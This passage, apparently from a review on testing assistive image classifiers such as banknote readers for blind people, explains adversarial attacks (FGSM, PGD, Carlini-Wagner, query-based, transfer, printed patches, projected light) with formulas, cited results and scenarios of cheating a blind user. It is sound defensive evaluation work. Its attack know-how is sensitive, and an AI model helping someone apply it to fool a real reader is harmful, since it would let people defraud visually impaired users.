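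The papers were also poor at describing failure. Seventy-eight gave no example of the tool going wrong, 68 did not explain when it would fail, and only two discussed the consequences. Half of the papers that involved people with sight loss gave examples of failures, compared with about 14% of those with no human study. Testing with users probably reveals failures that researchers would otherwise miss, although researchers who run user tests may also be more candid. The review covers only academic papers, and companies may run tests they don't publish.

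The problem seems to have persisted. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of navigation aids, concludes that "technical evaluation has largely displaced human evaluation". In the five studies for which it confirms the participants, 21 of 82 were sighted people wearing blindfolds. Blindfolded people are poor substitutes for blind users in a banknote test because they have never had to learn to aim a camera without seeing the screen, and they lack the habits, such as folding each denomination differently, that many blind people use to keep track of their cash. The survey also describes a better study, in which twelve blind and visually impaired volunteers used a device in daily life for seven months.

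### What ordinary errors reveal about attacks

Some researchers use the word "attack" for changes that nobody aimed at a particular model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report attack success rates for 36 image models. Their attacks were random shifts in colour and brightness, overlaid geometric patterns, manipulated objects, the artificial damage of ImageNet-C, and artistic versions of the object such as paintings. They did not limit the size of the changes or use the models' parameters to search for the most damaging ones. The results show how the models handle unusual pictures, but a 10% success rate here can't be compared with 10% under a deliberate search for the most damaging change.

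Larger models did better. A tenfold increase in the number of parameters went with a fall of 13.4 points in the average success rate, and a tenfold increase in training images with a fall of 3.2. Because larger models usually get more training data, Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted a formula that separates the two:

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images)

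By this estimate, ten times as much data lowers the rate by only half a point if the model stays the same size. That is discouraging for phone apps, which need small models. The smallest model in the study had 20 million parameters, about 70 times as many as the banknote classifier that Ovi and colleagues built for phones, so the formula can't give a reliable figure for a classifier that small. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether the trends would hold for attacks that use a model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the model's scores.

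Ordinary errors give a rough minimum for what an attacker can achieve, because he can choose notes that the app already misreads. If an app consistently misreads one in 50 worn fives as a twenty, a taxi driver who tries 50 worn fives on his own phone should find about one that passes as a twenty, without marking any of them. The errors also show which notes to attack first in a test, because a confusion that already occurs in ordinary photos is probably easier to cause than making a five read as a hundred. Shreya and colleagues' model read 190 five-euro notes correctly but misread 16 as tens, and Ovi and colleagues' models sometimes confused the 5 and 50 taka notes.

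A low ordinary error rate does not limit how high the error rate can be under attack, because an attacker does not choose changes at random. Robustness to one visible pattern may not even carry over to another. When Zimmerli and colleagues trained a model on pictures covered with geometric masks, it coped with masks of new shapes and sizes but not with masks in new colours.

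## Testing with small digital perturbations

Testers alter photo files because these attacks are easy to run and repeat, though they are an unlikely way to cheat a blind shopper. A developer can attack thousands of photos overnight without printing anything, then run the same test after the next update. The results show how close ordinary photos lie to the classifier's decision boundaries, but not how well the tool works on objects altered with ink or stickers.

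Each test needs a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change the attacker may make. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common ways to measure a change: the number of altered pixels (L0), the straight-line distance between the two images (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). Most of the tests below use L∞, where a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. These limits are based on what sighted people notice, so they are arbitrary for blind users, but using them lets developers compare their results with published ones.

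Testers usually alter the 224 by 224 pixel image that the network receives. This gives them more control than a real attacker would have over a shared photo, because the app still has to crop and shrink the photo before the network receives it.

### A ten, a twenty and 150,528 small changes

Suppose a banknote reader recognizes only tens and twenties. It multiplies each of its 150,528 inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score for a ten minus the score for a twenty, so the reader announces a ten if the sum is positive and a twenty if it is negative. The inputs range from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.001 (ignoring sign), and the sum for one photo of a ten is 1.0.

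An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input that has a positive weight by 2/255 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the gap by only about 0.000008, but they all push the same way:

150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.18

The gap falls from 1.0 to −0.18, and the reader announces a twenty. (Inputs already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so deep black print and white glare would weaken the attack a little.)

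If the attacker instead tossed a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each input, most of the changes would cancel out. With equal weights, the standard deviation of the shift would be √150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255, or about 0.003. Reversing a gap of 1.0 by chance would take a shift of more than 300 standard deviations.

A confidence threshold makes the attack harder. With two classes, a gap of 1.0 corresponds to a confidence of only 73%, so a tool with Seeing AI's threshold of 0.99 would reject this photo even before an attack. It would announce a ten only if the gap were at least 4.6, and the attacker would have to push the gap down to −4.6 to make it announce a twenty. That takes 16 of the 255 steps instead of two. Real networks can be far more fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues made a network confidently label their panda a gibbon with a change of about one step per value.

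Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That change is large, but the digits were almost pure black and white, and people could still read them.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that applies to every photo. It does have a gradient for each photo, which shows how a small change to each input would affect the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient as the attacker used the weights in the example. Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, break it into three steps: run the photo through the network and compute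 the loss, compute the gradient for every pixel, and move every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. As a formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the photo, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each part of the gradient, so every pixel value changes by exactly ε.

In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. To aim for a particular label, the tester computes the loss for that label and subtracts the gradient's sign instead of adding it. Banknote readers need to be tested with targeted attacks because a cheat profits from only some misreadings.

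FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient per photo. A tool that fails this test is easy to fool. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, one network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 87% of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes. The network's average confidence in the wrong labels was 96.6%, which is worrying for any tool that relies on a confidence threshold to filter out errors.

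Passing the test is much weaker evidence about a classifier than failing it. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, cites error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Making the budget 16 times as large hardly raised the error rate, probably because the gradient is a good guide to the network's behavior only near the original photo, and one large step goes well beyond that.

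Researchers disagree about how far the two-note example applies to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the FGSM direction than in random directions, which contradicts Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. But Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an original picture to its altered version and found that the score for the wrong label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a line made of many short segments with slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. The two-note example explains why tiny changes add up, but it can't be used to predict how large a change a particular network will withstand.

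### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones and computes a new gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size α is normally smaller than ε. The projection, Π, returns any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original photo to that limit. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, for example, a pixel value can reach the limit in four steps, then move back if the gradient changes sign.

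The search can get stuck, so testers repeat it from random starting points within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of several pictures. The runs ended at different altered images but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own networks. Later, stronger attacks lowered the robust accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network from 47% to 44%, and of their handwritten-digit network from 89.6% to 88.5%.

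PGD gives a reasonable estimate of the worst case within a budget. Developers should run it at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and plot the robust accuracy. If the reader gets 98% of photos right without an attack and almost none at one step, it will not look robust at any sensible budget. If accuracy stays high even at a budget large enough to turn the photo grey, the attack is not working properly.

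### Finding the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. For each photo it searches for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

Carlini and Wagner's attack minimizes the size of the change plus c times f, where f is the amount by which the best competing label still beats the one the attacker chose. The constant c balances the two terms. They searched over 20 values of c, with up to 10,000 optimization steps for each. They also rounded the results to whole pixel values, because an image file can't store fractional values and rounding may undo a very small perturbation. For one ImageNet network, they could cause errors by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel's values.

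The attack gives a distance for every photo and every wrong label, which shows a developer where her reader is weakest. She might find that a worn five needs a much smaller change to be misread than a crisp one does, or that it is closer to a twenty than to a ten. The attack takes far longer to run than PGD, so she may want to use it on only a few hundred photos.

The setting κ (kappa) makes the attack continue until the wrong label's score exceeds every other label's by a chosen margin. For a tool with a 0.99 confidence threshold, κ should be at least 4.6, the gap that gives 99% confidence when there are only two classes. With the 224 classes of Seeing AI's published model, a κ of 10 would be enough whatever the other scores were. At κ = 0, many of the errors the attack finds would fall below the threshold, so the tool would not announce them.

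Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a method that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Earlier attacks succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. The new attack found a working perturbation for every picture. Distillation had mostly stopped the earlier attacks from finding perturbations that still existed.

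### Attacks that use only the tool's answers

An attacker without access to the model's internals can still send it images and observe its outputs. If the tool displays confidence scores, the attacker can detect even small progress towards an error. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates the gradient by changing inputs slightly and recording how the scores change. Square Attack alters randomly placed squares in the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

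A tool that only speaks a banknote's denomination gives the tester a label but no confidence scores. Two attacks can work with labels alone. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the tool already misreads and moves it gradually towards the original photo, keeping the answer wrong throughout. GeoDA uses the labels to estimate the direction of the nearest decision boundary.

The number of queries these attacks use indicates how much work a black-box attacker faces. A typical Square Attack test allows 5,000 queries per picture. Google's reader takes 150 milliseconds per frame, so the full test would take about 12 minutes if software can feed the pictures in directly. A taxi driver who held each picture up to his phone and waited five seconds for the voice would need about seven hours. Camera noise would also mask small changes, so he would do better to try a few dozen visible marks.

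Query attacks also work on tools that read text from packets or screens. Many text readers first convert the picture to pure black and white, which removes faint changes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) therefore flipped whole pixels between black and white. They chose pixels on the edges of letters, where a change is hard to see, and used the reader's confidence scores to find the most damaging ones. Changing a single pixel often made Tesseract, a popular free text reader, mistake one English word for another.

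Balkanski and colleagues also attacked commercial software that major US banks use for cheques. The software reads the amount in digits and the amount in words separately and flags the cheque if they differ, so an attacker has to make it misread both amounts the same way. They found this much harder but still managed it. A banknote app might gain some similar protection by checking the overall design against the printed numeral.

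### Transfer from a surrogate

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by preparing the perturbation on a surrogate model, but the perturbation is usually less effective on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ordinary network and one trained on perturbed images. When they applied FGSM directly to the ordinary network, it misclassified 89.4% of the pictures. Perturbations made on the other network caused it to misclassify only 40.9%.

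Attacks transferred to the specially trained network caused more errors (19.6%) than direct attacks on it (17.9%). An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it, so FGSM probably missed some of the network's weaknesses. When a transferred attack causes more errors than a direct one, testers should check whether the direct attack is too weak before concluding that the model is robust.

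Transfer tests imitate an outside attacker reasonably well, but they make the tool look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest direct attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks. An outsider can narrow this gap with a better surrogate model or a larger confidence margin κ, since a perturbation that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's.

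### AutoAttack

High robust accuracy under PGD can mean that the model is robust or that the attack failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify a badly chosen step size and the usual loss, cross-entropy, as two frequent causes of failure. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for the correct class approaches 1. Eventually the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 100 can produce this effect without changing any of the model's answers.

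Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that such scaling doesn't affect. It is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, with a minus sign in front. For example, if a model gives a photo of a ten-euro note scores of 5 for the ten, 3 for the twenty, 1 for the five and 0 for the fifty, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if all four scores are 100 times larger. On one CIFAR-10 model, an improved PGD left 79.7% of pictures correctly classified when it used cross-entropy and 41.2% when it used the DLR loss.

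AutoAttack combines four attacks: the improved version of PGD run with each of the two loss functions, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest change that works, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The tester sets only the maximum size of the perturbation, so she can't weaken the test by choosing poor attack settings. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from papers that proposed defences, and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Square Attack alone was enough to reduce one handwritten-digit model's robust accuracy from the reported 64% to zero.

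According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard, used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defended models. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and a tool with a special defence also needs to be tested with attacks adapted to that defence.

The DLR loss needs scores for at least three classes, and the targeted form that AutoAttack uses needs four, so neither works on a banknote reader whose model only separates banknotes from everything else. The tester can use the difference between the two scores instead. AutoAttack also counts any change of label as a success, including errors that the tool would never announce because their confidence is too low, so the tester should run the altered photos through the complete tool, including its confidence threshold. The result may still make the tool look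 more robust than it is, because AutoAttack isn't designed to produce confident errors. The tester can search for those with a Carlini-Wagner attack and a suitable κ.

### The rupee app

The most direct published test of a tool for blind people is still Huang and Chen's 2022 attack on an Android app that reads Indian banknotes aloud. They could examine and run the app's model, but its format kept them from computing the gradients they needed, so they built a surrogate model and used it for a transfer attack.

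Huang and Chen compared the app's model with public ones and worked out that its developers had started from MobileNetV1, a small network for phones, and retrained the top 28 layers. The researchers retrained the same public network for the simpler task of telling 500-rupee notes from 100-rupee notes, the app's most common wrong answer for a 500. They then altered photos of 500-rupee notes to fool this two-class surrogate and tested the altered photos on the app.

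The app misread 28 of 50 photos, a success rate of 56% for the attack. Huang and Chen report that this is 143% higher than with the earlier method of Huang and colleagues, which implies a rate of about 23% for that method. The earlier method used only the public network, without retraining it to resemble the app's model. In Huang and Chen's example, the app identifies a 500-rupee note as a 2,000-rupee note. The same error with a real note in her change would cost a user 1,500 rupees. But they built the surrogate around the 100-rupee note, and their attack accepted any wrong label, whereas someone trying to cheat a user would need a particular one.

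With only 50 photos, the 95% confidence interval for the 56% error rate runs from about 42% to 69%. That interval accounts only for chance in which photos were chosen. The photos all came from the internet and showed the same denomination, and the app had read all of them correctly before the attack. Huang and Chen also counted every wrong label regardless of its confidence, so the 56% includes any errors that a stricter app would not have spoken aloud. The rate of spoken errors under attack could be much lower.

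They also attacked an app that names obstacles in uploaded pictures for visually impaired people. They show one picture that fooled it but give no success rate.

Their broader result, that they could attack 38 of 53 apps, is less alarming than it sounds. They collected 63,112 Android apps, found 394 with models in the format they were studying, and narrowed these down to 53 whose developers had adapted a public network. They counted an attack as successful if altered images could deceive the app without people noticing the change. They set no minimum share of images that had to deceive it, so an app that made a few errors may count the same as one that failed on nearly every picture. The 15 failed attacks aren't evidence of robustness, because in some cases the file listing the model's classes was missing, and in others Huang and Chen couldn't find enough pictures to train a surrogate.

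Their laboratory tests show more clearly what affects the success rate. With the same attack and 50 pictures per test, the rate was 24% for everyday objects and 78% for traffic signs. They attribute the difference to traffic signs looking much alike, as many banknotes also do. A flower classifier based on MobileNetV2, the network behind Seeing AI's currency model, was fooled 44% of the time, compared with 22% and 20% for versions based on two larger networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred worst, at 20%, probably because it made the smallest changes.

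Developers still build currency readers from well-known networks. *Robust and Real-Time Bangladeshi Currency Recognition* (2026) combines two of them, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, in a reader for visually impaired people. An attacker could imitate both, though a perturbation that must mislead both at once may transfer less well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Knaup, Holst and Lohweg, 2024) describes a later attack on banknote software, but that software checks whether a note is genuine, so the attack doesn't bear directly on recognizing denominations.

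### Models shrunk to fit a phone

Developers often make a model smaller and faster by quantising it, which means rounding its 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers with 256 possible values. The model's output then changes in steps instead of smoothly. The gradient is zero on each step and undefined at the jumps between them, so FGSM and PGD don't work directly on the quantised model, and a careless tester may mistake their failure for robustness.

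Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, ran ten attacks on models for microcontrollers, the tiny processors in cheap devices, and found that 8-bit models were generally more robust than 16-bit and 32-bit ones. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, attacked models of the same design through a surrogate model. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 before and after each attack, with the last row from Huckelberry and colleagues and the others from Costa and Pinto.

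| Attack | What the attacker sees | 8-bit model | 32-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Confidence scores | 87.5% → 87.5% | 88.3% → 24.7% |
| Square Attack (L∞) | Confidence scores | 87.5% → 82.3% | 88.3% → 6.1% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels only | 87.5% → 6.5% | 88.3% → 7.7% |
| GeoDA | Labels only | 87.5% → 13.0% | 88.3% → 11.0% |
| PGD on a surrogate | Labels only | 85.3% → 38.0% | 84.8% → 40.2% |

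The Boundary Attack left the 8-bit quantised model with 6.5% accuracy, though a developer who ran only ZOO would conclude that quantisation had made the model immune. Quantisation may still help a little, because the Boundary Attack and GeoDA needed larger changes to fool the 8-bit model, but they may just have searched less efficiently there.

Huckelberry and colleagues had the 8-bit model label 50,000 pictures and trained a surrogate model on those labels. The surrogate agreed with the 8-bit model on about 83% of pictures, which was enough for PGD perturbations with a budget of 8/255 to transfer. Labelling the pictures took between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip, and the attacker needed a wired connection that bypassed the camera. The attack lowered the 8-bit model's accuracy by 47 points and the 32-bit model's by 45. This small difference is weak support for the researchers'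 argument that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantised hardware.

The same attack did much less damage to a model that only decides whether a person is in the picture, lowering its accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest this is because a model with two classes has only one boundary to cross and no other wrong answer nearby. In Costa and Pinto's tests, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA had no effect on this task, even at 32 bits, where Square Attack cut accuracy from 91.3% to 37.6%. A model that vulnerable to one attack should not withstand two others completely, so those two probably did not run properly.

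Unlike these researchers, a developer testing her own app has the 32-bit original and doesn't need a surrogate. She can run AutoAttack on the original and give the altered photos to the 8-bit version, but the perturbations may not transfer. Costa and Pinto found that such perturbations transferred poorly. *AERIAL* (2026), which tested classifiers of brain signals rather than images, reports almost perfect transfer, with accuracy under attack of 22.8% for perturbations made on the 32-bit model and 22.6% for those made for the 8-bit model itself. The two studies used different quantisation schemes and kinds of data, so she should measure transfer on her own model and also run a label-only attack on the finished app.

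The software used to run models on phones seems to matter less. *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms* (2021) compares TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, the main options from Google and Facebook, using three attacks on three network designs. Neither was consistently more robust, and the results depended more on the model than on the software.

Shrinking a model can also add ordinary errors that a standard test misses. *Recti-Q* (2026) describes a network that seemed unharmed by rounding its parameters to 4 bits but lost four percentage points of accuracy on sketches of the same kinds of object. Developers should therefore repeat the tests on blind users' photos with the exact model they plan to ship.

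Rounding protects least against large changes. Costa and Pinto found that it can erase small perturbations but amplify bigger ones. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which are small areas of heavily altered pixels. On one ImageNet model, quantisation to 8 bits lowered the success rate of a patch attack from 92% to 62%. Patches made on one network design also worked on others. A patch is easy to print as a sticker, unlike a faint change to every pixel.

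## Testing with printed and physical changes

A tester who alters an image file knows exactly which pixel values the classifier will receive. If she prints the same change on an object, the printer, lighting, camera and app all alter it before it reaches the classifier. Faint perturbations often don't survive these alterations, but some visible marks do.

### From the object to the classifier

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots. Biton, Shams and colleagues printed three adversarial patches on a printer that costs about $35,000 and photographed them with three cameras (*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, 2025). On average, 99% of the pixels differed at least slightly from the digital originals. The largest difference in each photo averaged 221 levels out of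 255, compared with 8 levels in a typical digital test.

A printed pattern loses fine detail in the image as the camera moves away. A US banknote is 156 mm long, so if it fills the width of a 224-pixel image, each pixel covers about 0.7 mm of paper. At twice the distance, each pixel covers about 1.4 mm, and anything much finer blends into the area around it. A steep angle squashes the pattern in one direction, poor focus blurs neighbouring colours together, and lamps add tints and glare.

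The camera then adds random noise. When Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanging scene in a laboratory with an iPhone 16, 68% to 79% of the pixels changed between shots taken 30 seconds apart. Phones also sharpen photos and merge several exposures into one, and *Deepfakes* (2025) notes that users can only partly control this. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021), researchers gave several image processors the same altered sensor data, and each processor turned it into a different perturbation. A mark that fails on one phone may therefore work on another. Compression then discards more detail, and the app crops and shrinks the photo.

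Printing and scanning can cause errors even without an attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) tested models that decide whether a voter has filled in an oval on a ballot. Printing and scanning lowered their accuracy on ordinary ovals from over 99% to under 90% until the researchers added a filter to remove the noise.

### Photographing printed perturbations

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception v3, a large classifier whose parameters they had. They printed the pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages in normal indoor light, with a Nexus 5X phone pointed roughly straight at the paper. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to crop the pictures precisely. A blind shopper's photos would not have these codes to guide cropping.

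"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" compares the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with two iterative attacks, one of which aims for the label the model considers least likely. The "destruction rate" is the share of successful adversarial images that the model labels correctly after they are printed and photographed. Each row of the paper's results table is based on about 100 pictures.

| Attack | Budget (levels out of 255) | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of unaltered prints | Destruction rate |
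|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| FGSM | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Iterative, any wrong label | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Iterative, least likely label | 4 | 9.8% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 90.3% |

The attack that did the most damage to image files had the least effect on photographed prints, which at a budget of 4 were almost as easy to classify as unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtler changes, which the camera tends to destroy. In separate tests on files, changing the brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the FGSM perturbations, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

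Someone cheating a blind person with a banknote needs the classifier to give a particular wrong label, so it is mildly reassuring that the attack aiming for a specific label did poorly. But that attack aimed for the least likely label, which is an extreme target, and a five may be much easier to pass off as a ten than a dog as an aeroplane. The table also counts any wrong label as an error, so it doesn't show how often images still received the intended label.

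Kurakin and colleagues also held printed pictures up to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app misidentified a washing machine. They published a video of this but no success rate, so the percentages in the table apply only to Inception v3.

### Optimising over many views

Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to help their perturbations survive the camera. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method that does, called expectation over transformation (EOT). It looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

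E[log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original image and y′ is the label the attacker wants. Each t is one simulated view, with its own angle, distance, lighting and noise, and E is the average over many random views. P is the probability that the model gives to y′. The second term penalises visible change. In it, d measures the difference in colour between the altered and original versions in the same view, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. At each step, the computer draws a new set of views, calculates the gradient for each and changes the altered image x′ in the direction that most improves the objective on average.

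The logarithm in EOT's objective favours marks that work from every angle. Suppose that with one mark, a model assigns the wrong label a probability of 99% from the front but only 1% from the side, and with another, it assigns 60% from both. The average log probability is −2.31 for the first mark and −0.51 for the second, so EOT selects the second.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that Inception v3 would label it a rifle. In 100 photos from many viewpoints, the model labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in two. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photos and a baseball in ten. The researchers had full access to the model and tested only these two objects.

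A change designed with EOT may not work from views outside the simulated range, and widening that range generally requires a more visible change. Blind users hold objects at unusual angles and distances, so an attacker would need a larger mark to cover all of these views. A sighted shopper might notice the larger mark, so the need for it would deter attacks on sighted shoppers more than attacks on blind ones.

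### Patches and projected light

An adversarial patch drops the requirement that the change be faint. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, adapted EOT to find a small printed pattern p that works in any scene:

p* = the p that maximises E[log P(y′ | A(p, x, l, t))]

The operation A pastes the patch into picture x at location l after a rotation or change of size t, and the average now also covers different pictures and locations. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch beside a banana on a table, the classifier's answer changed from banana, at 97% confidence, to toaster, at 99%. A photo of a real toaster worked much less well. They suggest that classifiers learn to name the most conspicuous object in a picture, and that the patch is more conspicuous to the model than any real object.

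The patch fooled a third-party phone app only when it took up a large part of the picture. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker placed on the camera lens, rather than on the object, that caused real objects to be mislabeled in ways the attacker chose. A blind user might not notice such a sticker on the camera in her glasses, though the attacker would have to get hold of the glasses first.

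Projected light can change a classifier's output without marking the object. Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, aimed a projector at a printed picture of a horse and used a search program to vary the colour and position of one bright square. The classifier's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. These figures are the model's confidence for one picture, though writers sometimes cite them as a drop in accuracy for flat targets. With a toy car, the probability for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and the model classified it as "truck".

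Their follow-up suggests that optimising the light pattern matters less than it seemed. They tested ten toys, one for each class of the CIFAR-10 model, and added plain white light for comparison. White light alone cut the average probability of "airplane" from 100% to 15%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 13%. None of the lights affected the results for four of the ten toys. The model may just have been bad at handling bright light, a weakness that a developer could test for with a desk lamp.

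*Targeted physical evasion attacks in the near infrared domain* describes a newer attack on traffic signs that uses an infrared torch and a transparent film, which together cost less than $50. Many phone cameras filter out most infrared light, so a tester would have to check whether the attack works on her users' phones.

### Newer models and cameras

The test in *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) is unusually relevant to assistive tools because its targets included an envelope, a book and a binder, as well as a laptop and three road signs. Yuan and Zhang used EOT to design a patch for each object, printed it and took about 300 photos per object. The classifier, a Vision Transformer, is a more modern design than Inception v3. It gave the attacker's chosen label in 45% of all photos, but the rate varied greatly with distance and angle.

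| Distance | Less than 15° off centre | 15° to 45° | More than 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

The 66.9% figure doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because of which objects the researchers photographed from that position. The attack was white-box, so an attacker without access to the model's internals would probably do worse.

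Yuan and Zhang also checked the common shortcut of warping a patch with software and pasting it into a picture. For close, steep views, this predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real rate was 0.2%. Their own method, which rebuilds the scene in 3D, predicted that rate accurately but overestimated success beyond 3 metres. In further simulated tests, patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression almost never worked, while those optimised for changes of angle and size worked nearly as well as those made with full EOT.

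Other recent results differ on how much of an attack's effect survives printing. Biton and colleagues' patches lowered the average confidence of two object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66 when applied digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed as stickers. Those detectors are old, and the figures measure confidence, not error rates. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success with printed patches in real scenes. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that its attack on traffic signs still worked from various distances and angles, although the test signs were printed on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs.

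Commercial products have resisted attacks better, though not uniformly. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on the sign readers of four popular car models. Only 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack had any effect, a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The researchers had no access to the cars' recognition models. Some attacks still worked every time on certain cars, so the low average understates the risk for those cars.

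The ballot study shows most clearly why digital results can't replace physical ones. The researchers altered 500 empty ovals so that models would read them as filled. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, all six models misread every altered file. After the ovals were printed and scanned, one model still misread all of them, while the others misread 86%, 16%, 4%, 0% and 0%. The noise filter may have erased some of the perturbations, since the attack didn't account for it. A scanner also holds the paper flat at a fixed distance, unlike a hand-held phone.

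### When the same mark stays in view

Google's currency reader takes about 150 milliseconds per frame, so it can examine 20 frames in three seconds. Suppose a mark gives each frame an independent 10% chance of being misread. If one misread frame is enough to trigger an announcement, the chance of a wrong announcement in three seconds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the app waits for five frames to agree, the chance that any given five are all wrong is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

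Frames of the same object aren't independent, so a tool can't always avoid an error by waiting for several frames to agree. Suppose a mark on a banknote fools the classifier in one out of ten hand positions, and the user holds the note still. In a tenth of her sessions, every frame will be wrong. Li and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, found that a single perturbation applied to every frame of a clip could often fool a video classifier. Robohub's *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* describes a video test in which a detector missed a stop sign with stickers on it in almost every frame.

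The effect of repetition also depends on the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues found that car systems commonly keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed whenever the system could detect it, while one who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. For the same reason, it is harder to hide a stair from glasses that keep obstacles in memory, but a banknote reader that acts on its first confident frame gives an attacker many chances to fool it.

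*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) is based on comparing frames, which can reveal a patch as it enters the view. A mark on a banknote is usually there from the first frame, so comparing frames from clearly different angles is more useful. Yuan and Zhang's patches, for example, often stopped working when the camera moved.

### Packages, signs and banknotes

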